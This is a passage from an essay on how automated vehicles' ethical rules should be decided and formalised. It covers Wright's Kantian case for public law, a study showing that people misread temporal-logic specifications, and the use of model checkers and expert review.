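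Braking by default is easy to test, and sensible while a car's estimates of risk are poor. It also suits manufacturers, who would have less to build and less to defend in court. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though the article gives only personal views. But if the probabilities in the table were accurate, braking in a straight line would injure more than twice as many people as swerving onto the pavement.

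Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, rejects the premise that moral preferences should guide cars at all. The argument draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not because people reasonably disagree about how to apply them. It runs roughly like this:

1. People are equals, so nobody may impose their own ethical judgement on others when rights are in dispute.
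2. Only a legitimate public authority, acting for everyone, can settle such disputes.
3. A car that acted on popular ethical preferences would impose some people's judgement on others.
4. The car should therefore follow public law, and where two legal duties conflict, the authority must resolve the conflict.

Wright adds that it does not matter how the authority resolves a genuine dilemma, as long as its procedure is legitimate and it respects everyone's equal freedom. Germany and France could therefore have different rules and both be right.

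This affects the choice of logic. In Wright's example, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping outside military bases, and someone puts up a stop sign outside a base. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this conflict without contradiction. Some other logics can describe it but don't require anyone to remove it. Wright wants a logic that does both, and favours logics of belief revision, which record each change to a body of rules. By this standard, a merging table that leaves an action both obligatory and forbidden is useful for finding the conflict, but it cannot be a law while the conflict remains.

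Wright's argument about who should make the final decision is persuasive, and most of its opponents would accept it, since Paulo and Kirchmair also want binding regulation. The two sides disagree mainly about what legislators should listen to. A parliament choosing between three readings needs a reason for its choice, and Kant's principle does not provide one here. It could reasonably consult public opinion, provided people knew what they were choosing. Wright's argument also counts against Germany's present law, because the competent authority considered the question of numbers and left it open.

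### Can people read a formal rule?

Engineers often describe formal specifications as easy for humans to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, but none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

They therefore tested 62 adults from the general public and formal-methods research groups. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits. They had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plans that satisfied it would lose. Everyone had some training first and then answered 30 questions, with a bonus for correct answers.

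On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the test were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average.

The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher than the other 49, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and those with expertise were especially prone to overconfidence.

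Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is more worrying than the average score, because in a public consultation it would mean that people tended to approve faulty rules. The pedestrian-crossing formula that exempted speeding cars from stopping is such a rule. It looks right in the ordinary case and fails only in one that the reader has to think of.

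Participants did no better when the formulas were presented as indented English text or decision trees, so the symbols were apparently not the only difficulty. People can understand every line of a rule without foreseeing everything it permits.

Studies of people with some training have had mixed results. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic. Many misunderstood operators such as "until" when translating English into formulas but did well at translating formulas into English. In another study, which Siu and colleagues summarise, students on a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63%.

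The capture-the-flag task was demanding, and it used a grid game rather than traffic rules. A short ranking such as "people before property" is much easier to understand than a page of temporal logic. But the exponent in the Munich planner and the thresholds in ranked rules are at least as hard to read as the formulas in the test, and they often determine what the car does.

### Translation, simulation and expert help

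Recent tools try to save people from having to read formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a requirement into signal temporal logic, then translates the formula precisely back into plain language so that the user can correct it. In tests with seven language models, an expert audit and a user study, this feedback made the result depend much less on the quality of the first translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) adds short explanations that link each part of a sentence to part of the formula, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

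These aids help people check whether a formula matches what they meant. They may help less when the intended rule has a hidden fault, as with the smart home that would not evacuate in a fire. English text also did not improve scores in the capture-the-flag test.

For that problem, it is better to show people what the rule does, because anyone can form an opinion on the table with the cyclist without reading the three formulas that give different results for it. Engineers can take two readings of a rule, have a computer search for scenes in which they lead to different trajectories, and show the public both. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) built a planner that could support this. Its decision rule can be changed to fit different moral positions, and they offer it as a tool for judging whether a car's decisions are socially acceptable.

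Whoever selects the scenes then has considerable influence. A manufacturer could show a hundred scenes in which its rule looks good. The equal-treatment option shows how much a small change in presentation can shift the answers.

Formalisation therefore serves public debate mainly by letting experts question the formula on the public's behalf, much as accountants read company reports for people with pensions. Publishing a formula will not by itself let the public judge it, and may even lead people to approve a rule they would reject if they saw its consequences.

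Experts need model checkers as well as the formula, since familiarity with formal methods improved people's judgement only modestly. A model checker can determine whether every permitted behaviour is acceptable by a stated standard, which most participants failed to do. Experts also need to disagree in public. If a consumer group, a cyclists' association and a manufacturer had access to the same specification, each could search for the scenes that trouble it most, and it would be harder for any one of them to control which scenes are chosen.

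This arrangement requires companies to disclose more than a general promise. A German manufacturer that declares its car "designed to avoid and reduce harm" gives such groups little to test. If it declared that the car never raises one person's risk to lower another's, a single simulated scene could disprove the claim.
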